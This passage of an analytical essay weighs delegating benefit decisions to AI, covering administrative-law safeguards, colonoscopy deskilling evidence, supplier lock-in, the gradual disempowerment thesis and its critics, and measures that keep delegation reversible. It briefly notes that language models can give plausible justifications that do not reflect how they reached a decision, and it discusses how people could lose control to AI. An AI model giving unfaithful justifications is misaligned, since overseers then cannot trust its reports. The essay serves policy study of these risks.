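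Some of these cases would be simple. If the caseworker ignored the warehouse worker's payslips, the worker can point to them, and it doesn't matter whether software caused the mistake. It would be much harder to prove that an office relied too much on its software, for instance by refusing everyone it marked as high risk. Kazim and Tomlinson expect the evidence to lie in patterns across many decisions, which the government may not record or publish.

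### Limited delegation on the model of administrative agencies

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies they can't fully understand. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems to administrative agencies, which know more about their subjects than the legislature does and may drift away from the purpose it gave them. He is writing about using AI to govern AI, for example to propose the level of risk at which a company must test a model thoroughly. But the safeguards he takes from US administrative law could also apply to a benefits office:

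- **Limited mandates.** Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit about questions of major importance. A statute could likewise let AI calculate incomes and grant claims, without letting it refuse a disability benefit.
- **Stated reasons.** Courts check that an agency has considered the evidence and given its true reasons, even when they can't judge whether its decision was the best one. An office could require its system to cite the rule and the documents behind each decision.
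- **Public participation.** Before an office adopted a system, claimants could comment on what data it used and what error rate was acceptable, as the public can on an agency's proposed rules.
- **Matters that may not be delegated.** Caputo suggests that people should keep control of, or closely supervise, decisions such as the military use of autonomous AI. A government could add prison sentences to that list.

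This model addresses much of the case against delegation. Whoever grants the mandate can answer for it, and the claimant gets reasons to dispute. Reserving the gravest decisions for people meets much of Susienka's concern and still lets an office use AI for the many decisions in which nobody's dignity is seriously at stake.

The comparison is weakest on stated reasons. A court can question an agency's staff and read their emails if it suspects they made up a justification afterwards. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any output, and that justification may not describe how the model reached the output. Caputo hopes researchers will learn to inspect a model's internal workings and monitor its written reasoning, which might eventually reveal more than we can learn about a human agency. An office can't count on that yet, so it would also need the kind of testing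 required by Huq's right.

Someone also has to choose which decisions must be left to people. Susienka wants the public to debate this, and expects those decisions to include ones about liberty, health and close relationships. Offices that save money by delegating would probably leave few decisions to people if the choice were theirs.

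## The case against: dependence and the difficulty of reversing delegation

An office that delegates its decisions to an AI system can take them back at first, but ten years later it may be unable to, because the people who knew how to make those decisions have left. Some critics therefore worry less about any single delegation than about the combined effect of many. Even if each is reasonable by the expected-loss comparison, together they may leave a society unable to notice or correct the flaws it accepted in these systems at the start.

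*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that reasonable decisions to rely on AI can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change how AI is used. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise describes people losing control through a series of small, apparently sensible choices that each save time or money.

### How an office could lose the ability to go back

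Suppose a benefits office lets an AI decide its housing benefit claims because the expected loss is £125 per claim with the AI and £150 with caseworkers. In the second year, the office stops replacing caseworkers who leave. In the fourth, it redesigns its records around the AI and drops the notes in which caseworkers recorded what employers told them. By the sixth, the remaining staff only answer complaints, and the supplier knows this when the contract comes up for renewal. Nobody has decided a batch of ordinary claims without the AI for years, so nobody can say whether the AI's error rate is still 12%.

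With 100,000 claims a year, the AI saves £2.5 million annually. If a change in the law then raises its error rate to 32%, at £1,000 per error, the expected loss becomes £325 per claim, £175 more than with caseworkers. The episode costs about £1.5 million if the office can return the work to caseworkers within a month, but £35 million, or 14 years of savings, if it first has to recruit and train people for two years.

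The original comparison left this out. If going back takes two years, a 7% chance of such a failure each year is enough to cancel the savings. If going back takes a month, there would still be savings even with one failure a year, provided the office could repair the AI quickly. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how hard it is to go back.

### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Some hospitals use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors did without the AI after they had started using it for other patients.

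*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

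This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference can't explain the fall. But Zhou points out that the later patients examined without AI may not have been chosen at random. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients at higher risk, the others would have had fewer adenomas to find. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking.

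Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Perhaps the doctors simply looked less carefully when they had no help. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they used AI.

Later research found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

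| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after using the AI as before. The experienced doctors' small decline could easily be due to chance, but its confidence interval also includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

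Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If this explains the difference, the loss may be temporary, which would help an office that wants to stop delegating to AI. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors.

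None of these studies tested officials. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports experiments closer to office work, in which people who had come to rely on a system became worse at detecting even its obvious errors. He found that people relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on those that helped them deliberate. His article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

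A doctor who uses AI still performs every examination, while a caseworker whose office has delegated its claims stops deciding them altogether. The caseworker could therefore lose more skill, although applying a written income test is probably easier to relearn than spotting a small growth on video. The greater danger may be that nobody learns the job in the first place. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this "anticipatory disinvestment": people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, even before it can. An office with no caseworkers has to train new ones from scratch, whereas a caseworker who is out of practice may recover in weeks.

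### What happens when an institution withdraws a system

Zhou describes how the endoscopy unit at her own hospital tried an AI system for three months and then stopped using it. The unit found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the system and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stopping was easy because the unit had a direct comparison, the trial was short, and its doctors could still do the whole job.

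Public bodies have also withdrawn automated systems, often because a court or the public forced them to. In 2015, Michigan stopped letting its computer decide fraud cases alone. It still had staff who could re-examine the cases, but more than three years later it was looking for people to refund. A judge barred Arkansas's home-care algorithm after about two years of use. In Flint, people took over from the tool that located defective water pipes, and they found far fewer defective pipes than the tool had.

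These cases suggest that a government can switch a system off, even if repairing the damage takes years or the replacement is worse. But each system made only one kind of decision and had been in use for only a few years, so the cases are weak evidence about what would happen if a government tried to withdraw AI from half of its operations after a decade.

### Suppliers and the missing comparison

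A supplier gains leverage as the office's alternatives get worse. In the example, the office pays £5 per claim for the AI. If it could return to caseworkers with no switching costs, the supplier could charge up to £30 before leaving would save the office money. If rebuilding the workforce would cost £10 million, or £20 per claim over five years, the supplier could charge up to £50. Competition would limit the price only if another supplier could take over the office's records and procedures without rebuilding them.

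Losing a human comparison may be more serious because it hides the other problems. Poor performance can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did with Epic's sepsis tool, which did much worse in an independent test than the company had claimed. According to Sánchez, the tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in that test, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff had not noticed this in routine use. Sánchez explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how well a tool works across a whole population.

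The researchers who tested the tool could check it against patients' later illness, but no later event shows a benefits office whether its decision was right. The office can only find out whether a claimant was entitled to housing benefit if someone applies the rule correctly, and if new staff learn the rule from the AI's past decisions, they will learn its mistakes too. This is the easiest step to prevent, however, because an office needs only a small group of independent experts to decide a sample of claims each year without seeing the AI's answers.

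### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to a whole society. They think economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well partly because these systems can't function without people. People exert some of their influence over them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The rest comes from the need for human work and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without that need.

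In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. Firms produce what ordinary people want largely because those people have wages to spend. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink, so ordinary people would have less influence over what the economy produces.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruins the communities that follow it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems produced and spread most of a society's ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without a healthy human community to support it.

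States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to "rentier states", which are funded by revenue such as oil income and can more easily ignore their citizens. The comparison has limits, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil.

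This theory's most direct connection to social decisions is the need for officials. An official can question an order, refuse it, or apply a harsh rule with some discretion. Before Robodebt, Australian compliance officers made enquiries that could reveal a false debt. An office that replaces its caseworkers saves their wages but loses people who might have objected.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to correct the economy, or on voters to correct the state, can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, those people can buy what they need, but they now depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* adds that each correction sounds reasonable alone, but a declining need for people weakens all the systems at once.

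People could lose influence over social decisions without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. People could keep their votes but lose the expertise to contest AI systems' decisions, as *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) also describes. In the milder version of this outcome, people live comfortably but have little influence, while in the extreme version they can't secure even basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

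### Why critics doubt that people would lose control

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes on the gradual disempowerment paper, objects that people would still own companies, land and other capital even if nobody earned wages. All the income from AI could therefore go to human owners, and governments could tax any that went to AI systems. Owners would also decide which culture to pay for. The notes argue that if developers can make AI reliably do what people want, it is hard to see how heads of state and company directors would lose control, since honest AI advisers could warn them in time.

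The essay accepts that power could become concentrated in a few hands. It estimates that either this or a disaster caused by AI with the wrong goals is about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of everyone by AI that does what people want. This is an important correction to the claim about humanity as a whole, but a housing benefit claimant would probably still lose power if a few people held most of it.

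David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that owners are safe either. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he pointed out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The analogy shows that owning valuable assets now doesn't guarantee control of the assets that become valuable later. But other people displaced the aristocrats, so the analogy gives less support to the idea that AI systems would displace everyone.

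Other critics expect people to resist. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies for many kinds of disempowerment are political. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts such as Kulveit's include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest, organised opposition and social conflict.

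The history of automated decisions partly supports Jedlička. Dutch parents, journalists and politicians exposed the childcare benefits scandal, and the government resigned. But the tax authority had been using its risk model for about seven years by the time the parliamentary inquiry reported. Resistance also depended on people who could show that the decisions were wrong. If the argument from dependence is right, people will become less able to do this. Jedlička doesn't assume that resistance will succeed, and he lists lock-in among the social processes that could shape the future.

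### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will spread quickly enough to overwhelm institutions. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They distinguish inventing a method, developing products that use it, and diffusion, in which people and organisations slowly adopt those products and adapt to them. A better language model may appear every few months, but a benefits office still has to buy a system, connect it to old records, satisfy the law and retrain its staff.

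Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption in safety-critical and other consequential settings to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it spreads. This lag would give a government time to learn from early mistakes. They also recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

The evidence on how quickly institutions adopt AI is mixed. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the sepsis tool before anyone had tested it independently, and the United Arab Emirates has set a two-year deadline for bringing AI agents into half of its government. But most of the first AI agents in its federal government only support employees, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

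Slow adoption doesn't guarantee that an institution can reverse it. An office that takes 20 years to replace its caseworkers with AI may end up depending on it just as heavily as one that takes two. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, so their argument is compatible with slow adoption. The disagreement is mainly about whether institutions will use the extra time to keep control or grow more dependent.

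### When refusing is hard to reverse

Delaying delegation can also do permanent damage. A benefits office with a growing backlog can adopt AI later and clear the queue, but tenants evicted while they waited won't get their homes back. An office that delegates in a crisis will have little time for trials and little bargaining power with suppliers.

Competition strengthens the point in other areas. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that once armed forces depend on AI, removing it would endanger a nation's security. A state that never adopted it might face the same danger if its rivals did. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* goes further, arguing that failing to hand control to AI that really shares our aims could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

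That last argument depends on a condition that today's systems don't clearly meet. An office that waits for a more reliable system can usually delegate later, and may get a cheaper and better system. Rivalry also matters much less to a benefits office than to an army, because no foreign competitor will take over its claimants. For most social decisions, the main drawback of refusing to delegate is the harm that slow or mistaken officials do in the meantime. That harm can be a good reason to delegate now, but it is also a reason to delegate in a way that the office can undo.

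### Measures that keep delegation reversible

A legislature could make each delegation expire after, say, three years unless the office makes a fresh case for it, so that nobody has to make the case for stopping. But an expiry date is useful only while the office still has an alternative. If no caseworkers remain when the date arrives, refusing to renew would stop people's benefits, so legislators will almost certainly renew.

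Having people decide a random share of claims helps preserve that alternative. If caseworkers decide a tenth of the 100,000 claims at an extra £25 each, the arrangement costs £250,000 a year. Suppose these caseworkers can train others, cutting the time needed to go back from two years to six months. The failure in the earlier example would then cost about £8 million instead of £35 million. If such a failure has a 5% chance of happening each year, the arrangement avoids an average loss of about £1.4 million a year, more than five times its cost.

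The selection has to be random. If people received only the difficult claims, they would lose practice at ordinary ones, and the office couldn't fairly compare their error rate with the AI's. But in the Polish study, the doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they still did some examinations without AI. If AI use did cause that fall, a separate team that never uses the AI might work better than having everyone alternate.

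Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians work without AI, though he notes that researchers still need to test whether such audits improve safety. Spatola wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it. An office that already plants known errors in its caseworkers' files could run both tests by also including some files with no AI recommendation.

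A fallback plan also needs testing. The office receives about 400 claims per working day, and its caseworkers decide 40 of them. If it switched the AI off for a week, about 1,800 claims would be waiting by Friday. This test would show whether staff can still find the records they need and know which claims to decide first, such as those from tenants facing eviction. It would be more informative without warning, because managers could otherwise bring in extra staff for the week.

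Finally, the office could expand delegation in steps and tie each step to a measured error rate. In the basic comparison, the AI becomes the worse choice once it gets more than 14.5% of claims wrong. If experts re-examine 1,000 random claims and find errors in 12%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 14%, so the office can reasonably continue. With a sample of 200, the same result would give a range of about 7.5% to 16.5%, which is too wide to justify expanding. A rise in errors should also automatically return some claims to people, so the office can't dismiss its caseworkers as soon as the first step succeeds.

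These measures cost a benefits office little compared with the losses they could prevent, but managers may see the reserve staff as waste in any year without a failure. A legal duty to keep them would help. Such a duty is harder to sustain among rivals who gain from dropping it, as companies and armed forces might. Those rivals would probably have to agree on common limits.
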